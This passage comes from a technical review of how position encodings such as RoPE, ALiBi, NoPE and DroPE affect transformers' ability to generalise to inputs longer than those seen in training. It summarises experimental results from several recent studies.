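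This works because random gaps vary in size. In a long training text, about 39 per cent of the gaps are less than half the average, so the model often trains on gaps as small as those in a text twice as long. It rarely trains on a text in which every gap is that small, which may be why accuracy still declines with length. The drawback is that a fixed offset no longer corresponds to a fixed angle, so a head can't find the previous token by matching a one-step rotation.

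When copying sequences, a sinusoidal model with random positions was still about 80 per cent accurate on inputs twice the trained length. A model with no position encoding was about 20 per cent accurate at only one and a half times that length. The spread of positions had to match between training and testing. With rotary embeddings, average accuracy at unseen lengths was 83.7 per cent, but it fell to zero when training positions clustered around the middle of the range and test positions remained evenly spaced.

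Random positions barely changed average accuracy on seven reasoning tests at familiar lengths (35.94 per cent, against 35.84 for the ordinary model) and raised it at longer ones (35.78 per cent, against 34.47). The longer inputs were not very long, though. The trained length for each test was its median input length, which ranged from 13 to 439 tokens. Shimizu and colleagues used models of around 100 million parameters, and as of 2026 the method remains untested at the scale of commercial models.

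### Removing the encoding after pretraining

A more drastic repair, which Gelberg and colleagues call *DroPE*, is to remove the rotations altogether. They train a model with RoPE, then switch off the rotations in every layer and continue training briefly at the original length. Without rotations, there are no unfamiliar angles, and the model relies on its causal mask for order. The p-RoPE models described earlier leave only their slowest pairs unrotated.

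RoPE is still useful early in training, because a model without it learns positional patterns slowly. If a text repeats a single token, every head without an encoding attends equally to all the copies, so the query and key matrices receive no gradient from that text. Real texts vary, but token vectors begin training close together, and Gelberg and colleagues prove that the gradients towards positional patterns are therefore small. In their tests, a model with half a billion parameters that dropped RoPE for the last 2 billion of 16 billion training tokens matched the perplexity of one that kept it throughout.

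With DroPE, SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a trained length of 2,048 tokens, found 74.92 per cent of the facts hidden in long texts. With YaRN, it found 48.25 per cent, about what it would find at twice the trained length if each text were cropped to its last half. Llama 2 7B averaged 26.08 on three long-text tasks with DroPE, 21.88 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.14 with YaRN.

The comparison favours DroPE, because the rescaled models had no extra training. DroPE needed 20 billion tokens of extra training for Llama 2 and between 30 and 120 billion for SmolLM. By our calculation from their batch sizes, Peng and colleagues used about 2.5 billion tokens to fine-tune models with YaRN, but they trained on long texts. A fairer test would give both methods the same computing budget. On short inputs, SmolLM with DroPE nearly matched the original model on six reasoning tests after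 30 billion tokens and exceeded it after 120 billion, though the extra training may account for that gain.

Dong and colleagues' results also call for caution, because their model without position encoding, which was also produced by continued training, failed at twice the trained length until they interpolated its positional vectors. Gelberg and colleagues added a step to SmolLM that normalises queries and keys, which could limit the size of the logits, but they didn't use it for Llama 2. The conflict between the two studies' results remains unexplained. DroPE dates from December 2025, and its published tests only cover models of up to 7 billion parameters.

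### More tokens share the same attention

Even if every angle occurred in training, a longer text *dilutes* attention, because the softmax divides a total weight of 1 among more tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a logit 10 higher than all the others, which are equal. In a text of *n* tokens, its weight is *e*¹⁰/(*e*¹⁰ + *n* − 1).

| Tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Lead needed to keep 84% |
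|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 84% | 10 |
| 32,768 | 40% | 12.1 |
| 131,072 | 14% | 13.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 15.5 |

To keep the same attention weight in a longer sequence, a relevant token's logit must exceed the others by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the length. Log-scaled attention therefore multiplies the logits by a factor that also grows logarithmically, which widens the gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens.

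Liu and colleagues' model with a base of 500 helps to separate the effect of dilution from that of unfamiliar angles. Every pair completed several turns in training, yet perplexity still rose from 9.49 at 128,000 tokens to 51.28 at a million. Log-scaling reduced perplexity at a million tokens to 19.07, so much of the rise seems to come from dilution, although Liu and colleagues did not present this as a test of dilution. New combinations of angles may account for some of the remaining rise.

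YaRN's sharpening may also counteract dilution, but the evidence is mixed. Dilution should affect late tokens most, since a token near the start has no more tokens to attend to than it had in training. But Peng and colleagues found that the sharpening improved perplexity about equally at all positions in texts of 16,000 tokens. It may instead compensate for changes that the slower rotations make to the logits.

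ALiBi limits dilution by penalising distance, which gives remote tokens so little weight that adding more of them hardly matters. But the penalty also applies to remote tokens that the model needs. Gelberg and colleagues tested models at twice the trained length on a task that required picking out one of several facts by its label. An ALiBi model found none of the facts, while the DroPE model found 41.6 per cent. With any position encoding, a head that searches the whole text for content has to score its matches further above the other tokens as the text grows.

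## Which geometric properties predict length generalisation

Testing a model on long inputs is slow and expensive, so it would help to predict the results from a property of its position vectors or attention logits. The earlier sections suggest five candidates: a low-dimensional position curve, a smooth position curve, translation invariance, similarity that falls with distance, and the rotation speeds that the model uses. There is a plausible argument for each. Most of the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks, where researchers can change only the encoding.

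### Low dimension

The position tables described so far don't support the idea that a low-dimensional curve helps a model generalise past its trained length. Such a curve follows a simple rule, which a model might learn and go on applying to longer texts. But GPT-2's table has far more of its variance in three dimensions than the sinusoidal encoding does, and GPT-2 can't take longer texts at all, while sinusoidal models do badly on them.

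The simplest curve is a straight line, but a head with straight-line positions can favour only the first token or the current one, as explained earlier. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to ALiBi's distance penalty. Han, Chai and Wang trained a one-layer, one-head ALiBi model to find the previous token in texts of up to 20 tokens. At later positions it was right 18 per cent of the time, while a model with two layers of four heads was right every time. The encoding was equally simple in both models, so its dimension can't explain the difference.

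Better evidence exists for a related property of trained heads, the share of the keys' average squared length that lies along a single direction common to all tokens. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained one-head models on strings of 8 to 16 random tokens to output the token *K* places before the last one. In a rotary model with *K* = 3, this share was about 80 per cent. It dropped to 7 per cent when they removed the softmax and used the raw scores as weights. On strings of 48 tokens, accuracy was 100 per cent with the softmax and 7 per cent without it, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

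Both models used rotary embeddings, so the comparison is fairer than one between different encodings. But removing the softmax changes far more than how concentrated the keys are, and the measurement is of a trained head's keys rather than the dimension of a position curve.

### Smoothness and the addition model

A smooth position curve makes a head's logits change gradually with position. We might therefore expect the head to respond to positions not seen in training much as it does to nearby positions that were, and a model with jagged position vectors to fail at those unseen positions.

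Song and Zhong's addition model seems to fit this pattern. Only about 50 per cent of the strength of its positional Gram matrix lay in low frequencies, compared with about 99 per cent for GPT-2. The model was over 99 per cent accurate on sums like those in its training data, but under 20 per cent on numbers shorter than five digits.

This single case doesn't prove anything, because the two models differ in too many ways. The addition model was trained on a different task and different data from GPT-2, and Song and Zhong did not train a second addition model with smooth position vectors. The addition model also failed on short numbers, where every position had appeared in training but the digits stood in different places. The units digit of the first number is the third character in "123+456" but the eighth in a sum of eight-digit numbers. A model that has learned to add the digits at two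 particular positions will fail on short numbers whether its position vectors are smooth or jagged.

Later results suggest that addition itself is the difficulty. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained models with nine different encodings to add binary numbers of up to 32 digits. None could reliably add 256-digit numbers, even with the sinusoidal encoding, whose Gram matrix is smooth. To isolate the effect of smoothness, we would have to train several models on the same sums and vary only a smoothness penalty, like the one Kamai and colleagues applied to stars.

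### Translation invariance of vectors and of logits

Many useful operations, such as attending to the previous token, work the same way at every position in a text. An encoding that treats all positions alike should therefore let a model apply what it has learned to new positions.

Singh and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. With *K* = 1, a rotary model's accuracy fell gradually from 100 per cent at 12 tokens to 83 per cent at 48, while a model with a learned table was perfect within the trained range and close to guessing beyond it. The contrast also appeared in a two-layer model with four heads per layer, which had to output the token three places back at every position. On 48-token texts, the rotary version stayed at 100 per cent and the learned-table version fell to 37 per cent, which is about what we would expect if it were right at the 16 trained positions and guessing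 at the other 32.

RoPE's logits depend on position only through the offset, so the head attends most to the same offset at every length, unless a longer text adds an offset that scores higher. With a learned table, training never updates the vectors beyond position 16, so they contain no information about the task. At longer lengths, the one-head model with this table still attended most to a fixed position inside the trained range.

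Stretching the table by interpolation did not help, even though Karypis and colleagues had extended GPT-2 fivefold in this way. The tasks probably account for the difference. In a table stretched from 16 to 48 positions, a head that learned to attend one token back attends three tokens back. A language model can often predict the next word despite this error, but a model that has to name one particular token will get it wrong.

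Making scores depend only on the offset is not enough for length generalisation, however. The model without a softmax used the same rotations, and it failed too. Many combinations of rotary waves give the right scores at the offsets seen in training but differ at larger ones, and training without the softmax produced a combination that gave the wrong scores at larger offsets.

### An exact condition for one head

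Han and colleagues work out when an offset-based head will succeed at a task that specifies which earlier token each position should attend to. They consider a single head that attends by position only. If its logit depends only on the offset and is highest at a single offset *c*, the head attends *c* places back at every position with at least *c* tokens before it.

They then ask whether some head of this kind solves the task at the trained length and is right at nearly all new positions as the text grows. Provided that the number of positions to be scored also grows, such a head exists if and only if both of these conditions hold for some offset δ*:

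- The share of new positions that need an offset other than δ* shrinks to zero.
- The encoding allows a head that solves the task at the trained length and has its highest peak at δ*.

Finding the previous token meets the first condition, since the offset is always 1. Copying the first half of a text into the second half does not, because the required offset is half the text's length, which is 10 in a text of 20 tokens and 30 in a text of 60. A head that learned to look back 10 places will attend to the wrong token in the longer text. Reversing a text does not meet it either, because the required offset varies within a single text.

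The requirement of a highest peak excludes heads whose logit keeps rising with the offset, which always attend to the first token, whatever the length. A slow rotary wave can rise for thousands of tokens, so RoPE allows such a head in principle. But when Han and colleagues fitted a rotary head to this task at 20 tokens, the fit produced a different solution. The head was right at 80 per cent of the new positions in a 30-token text and at 20 per cent in a 60-token text.

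The same fitting procedure can score any encoding on any task before anyone trains a transformer. It fits a position-only head at 20 tokens, applies the same weights to a longer text, and measures the share of new positions where the head attends correctly. The table compares this score at 60 tokens with the accuracy of trained models on longer texts. Guessing would give about 0.08.

| Encoding | Token to find | Score before training | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads |
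|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 5 places back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| RoPE | previous | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| RoPE | half the text back | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sinusoidal | 3 places back | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Sinusoidal | first | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Learned table | previous | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Learned table | first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ALiBi | previous | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| NoPE | first | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

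A translation-invariant Gram matrix is a poor predictor of length generalisation. Sinusoidal encodings have one, but in the sinusoidal rows the model could not reliably find the token three places back in longer texts. A suitable head matrix *M* exists for any fixed offset, but training finds a different *M*, which makes the logits depend on absolute position. For fixed-offset tasks, we need to know whether the logits are translation-invariant, and a plot of the position vectors can't show that.

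Invariant logits don't help when the target has a fixed absolute position. The learned table performed perfectly when the target was always the first token, because that token has a trained vector at any text length. In this implementation, all positions beyond the trained range also shared the last trained vector, so the model never used an untrained one.

### Why no encoding sometimes does best

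The results of Kazemnejad and colleagues seem to conflict with the case for built-in invariance. They compared NoPE with a sinusoidal encoding, RoPE, ALiBi and T5's learned offsets, using models with about 100 million parameters on small reasoning and copying tasks, including addition and sorting. NoPE did best overall on problems longer than those in training, even though it has no built-in dependence on offset. In the simple averaging example earlier, similarity depended on the ratio of two positions, not their difference.

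The conflict is partly about the source of the invariance, since a model can learn to attend by offset without an encoding that requires it. After training, the NoPE models' attention patterns resembled those of the T5-style models, whose logits contain a term that depends on the offset.

The tasks also differ from those of Singh and colleagues. In sorting, the next token to output depends on the values of the items, so it is not at a fixed offset. Han and colleagues exclude such tasks from their theorem because a head can find the target by its content. The studies do not contradict each other, because rotary embeddings can be the best choice for finding the token five places back and still be a poor one for sorting.

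### Similarity that falls with distance

If attention declines with distance, the extra distant tokens in a longer text should do little harm. ALiBi is the clearest test of this because its penalty guarantees that the positional part of the logit falls with distance.

Singh and colleagues also ran their task with ALiBi and with a T5-style encoding. On 48-token strings, the ALiBi model found the previous token about 97 per cent of the time, but found the token two places back only 11 to 13 per cent of the time because it kept attending to the previous token. ALiBi's penalty always favours nearer tokens, so it can't make the second-nearest score highest. The T5-style model learned to look back two places, but its accuracy fell from 100 to 44 per cent because all distant tokens share one learned number and together take attention from the target. The rotary model stayed at 100 per cent, even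 though RoPE does not guarantee that attention scores decline with distance.

Finding a particular token therefore requires a peak at the right offset, and a general decline with distance is neither necessary nor sufficient. A decline may still help with ordinary text, where nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. But a model with such a decline can fail when the information it needs is far away. Gelberg and colleagues' ALiBi model found none of the labelled facts in texts of twice the training length.

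The two studies disagree on whether ALiBi can find the previous token with a single head. Han and colleagues report 18 per cent accuracy, while Singh and colleagues report 97 per cent. Singh and colleagues' ALiBi model may have suppressed attention to the current token based on that token's content, as GPT-2's early heads do, which would leave the previous token as the nearest candidate. They found evidence of this in their rotary model with *K* = 1. Neither paper explains why only one of the two ALiBi models learned to find the previous token.

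### How data determine the frequencies in use

In rotary encodings, the rotation speeds of the dimension pairs a model uses could predict length generalisation. A model that relies on slowly rotating pairs might handle long distances better, or one that spreads its reliance across many pairs might distinguish positions more reliably.

In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) studied why models use some frequency pairs more than others. They measured each pair's importance by the average squared amplitude of the wave it adds to the logit, which equals the average squared product of the query and key lengths in that pair. Because it includes the keys, this measure avoids the problem with measuring queries alone. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, importance was nearly equal across pairs before training and strongly concentrated in the slow pairs afterwards. It hardly differed between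 a set of general instructions and a set of maths problems.

Their theory relates the useful speed to the distances between dependent tokens in the data. For a pair with speed θ, they define the contrast between tokens at offsets *r* and 0 as 1 − cos(θ*r*). The contrast increases until the pair has made half a turn and then decreases, so beyond that point two different offsets can have the same contrast. If the relevant offsets run from 0 to *W*, a pair avoids this ambiguity only if θ*W* ≤ π. The fastest speed within this limit gives the most contrast, so the best speed is π/*W*. For dependencies that extend over 128 tokens, this is 0.025 radians per token, or one turn every 256 tokens.

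To test this, they trained small models on sequences of 4,096 noisy values, divided into blocks whose values varied around a common level. The models always had to recover the value 16 places back. Lengthening the blocks from 32 to 2,048 values lowered the average speed in use. The best-fitting curve was 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π divided by the block length.

The result depends on the half-turn limit, which is an assumption. In these data, correlation falls steadily to zero over the length of a block. We calculate that without the limit, the average contrast would be highest at a full turn per block, a speed of 2π divided by the block length. The measured speed is much closer to π divided by the block length, so the limit seems to describe what training does. This evidence is limited, though, because the measured speed is an average over a range of pairs.

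A second test used school maths problems. Models trained on problems with ten operations used slower pairs than models trained on problems with two, and the longer problems had broader dependencies.

### When slower rotations help on longer inputs

Position interpolation stretches the offset that a head favours. Wu and colleagues' account also implies that this helps if the relevant distances grow with the length of the text, but harms the model if they stay the same.

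One trained model showed both outcomes. It read eight pairs of items and labels, followed by a query whose correct label was always in the fifth pair, 7 or 8 places back. With 16 pairs, the model still attended at the same offset. Halving the rotation speeds moved its attention to around the middle of the longer list, where the ninth pair is 15 or 16 places back. Halving the speeds therefore helps if the task is to find the middle pair, but hurts if the task is to look back a fixed distance. The trained weights and rotation speeds are the same for either task, so we could not predict the outcome from a plot of the frequencies in use.

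Arithmetic is closer to the fixed-distance case, because adding more sums to a list of unrelated sums doesn't move the digits of any one sum further apart. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on long lists of such sums, using numbers of one to five digits. Without interpolation, the model did well up to its trained length of 4,096 tokens and failed beyond it. With interpolation, it got some answers right in longer lists, but accuracy fell at every length, including lengths it had handled well before. At 16,000 tokens, the perplexity on answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing uniformly among the digits.

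Ordinary language seems to be closer to the stretching case. Wu and colleagues split the same text into coarser and finer tokens and found that the statistical dependence between tokens fell with distance in a similar way each time. This evidence is indirect because changing the token size changes the unit of distance but not the length of the text. Longer documents contain longer-range connections, but adjacent words remain one word apart however long the document is.

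Some evidence also suggests that models generalise better to longer texts when they use more of the available frequencies. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant of RoPE called PoPE in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings*. In RoPE, a token's content determines both the length of each coordinate pair and its angle before rotation, so content can shift the offset at which the pair contributes most to the attention score. In PoPE, content determines only the length, and the angle comes from the position and a learned constant. Trained PoPE models used more of the available frequencies than RoPE models did. They also still worked well on texts longer than those in training without any adjustment, while RoPE models got much worse.

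PoPE both separates content from position and spreads use over more frequencies, so either change could explain its better results on long texts. Wu and colleagues' models are some evidence against a general benefit from spreading use, because concentrating it on slow pairs suited data with broad dependencies.

### Nine encodings on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared a wider range of encodings by training small causal models on problems of 8 to 32 items and testing them on up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine encodings: NoPE with and without an opening marker, sinusoidal, RoPE, RoPE with YaRN scaling, ALiBi, and three kinds of learned offset encoding, including T5's. They did not test a learned table of absolute positions. They trained each of the 27 combinations five times and counted a task as solved only if a single run scored at least 90 per cent, after correcting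 for guessing, at every problem size.

No encoding did best everywhere. The table gives some of the tasks that separated them.

| Task | What succeeded up to 256 items |
|---|---|
| Output the symbol at a given position, always among the first 20 | Sinusoidal encoding, among others |
| Find the last earlier copy of the current symbol and output what followed it | Relative encodings, in 5 of 27 combinations |
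| Track nested brackets of one type, to any depth | NoPE with an opening marker, in 1 of 27 combinations |
| Decide whether a graph contains a given link, with training labels on every link | One learned offset encoding, in 1 combination |

We think the successes can be explained by what each task requires, though the study did not examine the heads that the models learned. Looking up one of the first 20 positions requires absolute positions that all occur in training. Finding what followed an earlier symbol requires an offset of one place. For brackets, a head can count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, then average over the sequence so far. The average is zero exactly when every bracket has been closed, so the head can check this without using the brackets' positions.

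In the bracket experiment, only one of the five runs of the successful combination reached 256 pairs, so another set of runs might have produced no success. With bracket depth limited to four, no combination reached 256 pairs. Each model had only 8,192 training examples, so some failures might disappear with more data.

Still, the task mattered more than the encoding in most of these tests. No encoding succeeded at full length on ten of the 16 tasks or groups of tasks in the main comparison. These ten include binary addition, finding whether a path exists in a graph, and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Checking whether a string contains any ones was easy to extend to longer strings. The choice of encoding determined the outcome only for tasks of intermediate difficulty.

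### New distances at a familiar length

A longer text usually introduces both new positions and new distances. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separated the two by keeping every text at 256 tokens. The models had to copy ten random tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in testing. In a second version of the task, they had to copy only the even numbers.

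All the encodings worked well at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best, ALiBi came next and RoPE did worst. Every offset in the test had also occurred in the 256-token training texts, so unfamiliar angles can't explain RoPE's result. However, the model had not had to use those offsets for copying during training.

This result fits Singh and colleagues' better than it first appears to. A rotary head that learns to look back about 20 positions does so anywhere in the text, which helps when the offset stays the same but not when the delay changes to 60. A model without a position encoding may be more likely to search for the marker next to the source, which would still work when the delay changes. Nevermann and Gros did not inspect the models to check this. They suspect the difficult step is measuring the distance back to the previous marker.

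The ranking also depends on model size. The main models had eight layers and 512-dimensional vectors. With much shorter vectors, NoPE had trouble learning the copying task even at the trained delays, and RoPE and ALiBi did better. The main results show the best of five runs, but Nevermann and Gros report only minor differences between runs.

Training on delays of 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 5 made models accurate at more delays outside the trained range, but the gain was smaller than the increase in the trained range. In a separate test, adding the even-numbers task at delays of 45 to 55 made the NoPE and ALiBi models better at ordinary copying at those delays, but worse at delays of 15 to 25, where they had been trained to copy. RoPE models changed little at either range.

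### Has anyone forecast the outcome from a plot?

None of these studies used a plot of a model's position vectors to predict its accuracy on longer inputs and then tested the prediction. Han and colleagues come closest, because they compute their score before training. Across 35 combinations of encoding and task, the six on which their one-head models generalised all had a score of 1.00, and the highest score among the other 29 was 0.36.

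However, a simple rule predicts length generalisation about as well as the score does. The rule predicts success when a relative encoding is used for a task with a bounded offset, or an absolute encoding for a task with a fixed position. Among the combinations that the models could learn at all, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for the score and 0.85 for the rule, a difference within the margin of error. Han and colleagues say that the score explains why the rule works, and don't claim that the score predicts better.

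The score also predicts accuracy much less well for deeper models, where its rank correlation with accuracy fell to 0.31 with two layers and 0.28 with four. High scores still usually meant success, but many models with low scores also succeeded, as the ALiBi and NoPE rows of the earlier table show. A model with more layers and heads can find its target by content or combine several steps, and the score misses both because it measures only what one head can do using position alone.

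A forecast based on the task alone did fairly well in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison. C-RASP is a small programming language that can combine information from different positions only by counting earlier tokens with some property. Predicting that models will generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a C-RASP program can solve gets 13 of the 16 outcomes right. This is a modest improvement over predicting failure every time, which gets 10 right. One of the three errors was on the task of finding what followed an earlier symbol, which requires attention to particular content.

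How a model works through a problem can matter more than its position encoding or a description of the task. Altabaa and colleagues also gave all the tasks except those with hidden positions to five commercial and open language models, which had to answer immediately. On the largest problems, with 128 items, these models succeeded reliably only at simple checks for a single item. When GPT-5 could write out intermediate steps first, it solved most of the tasks at that size with the same position encoding.
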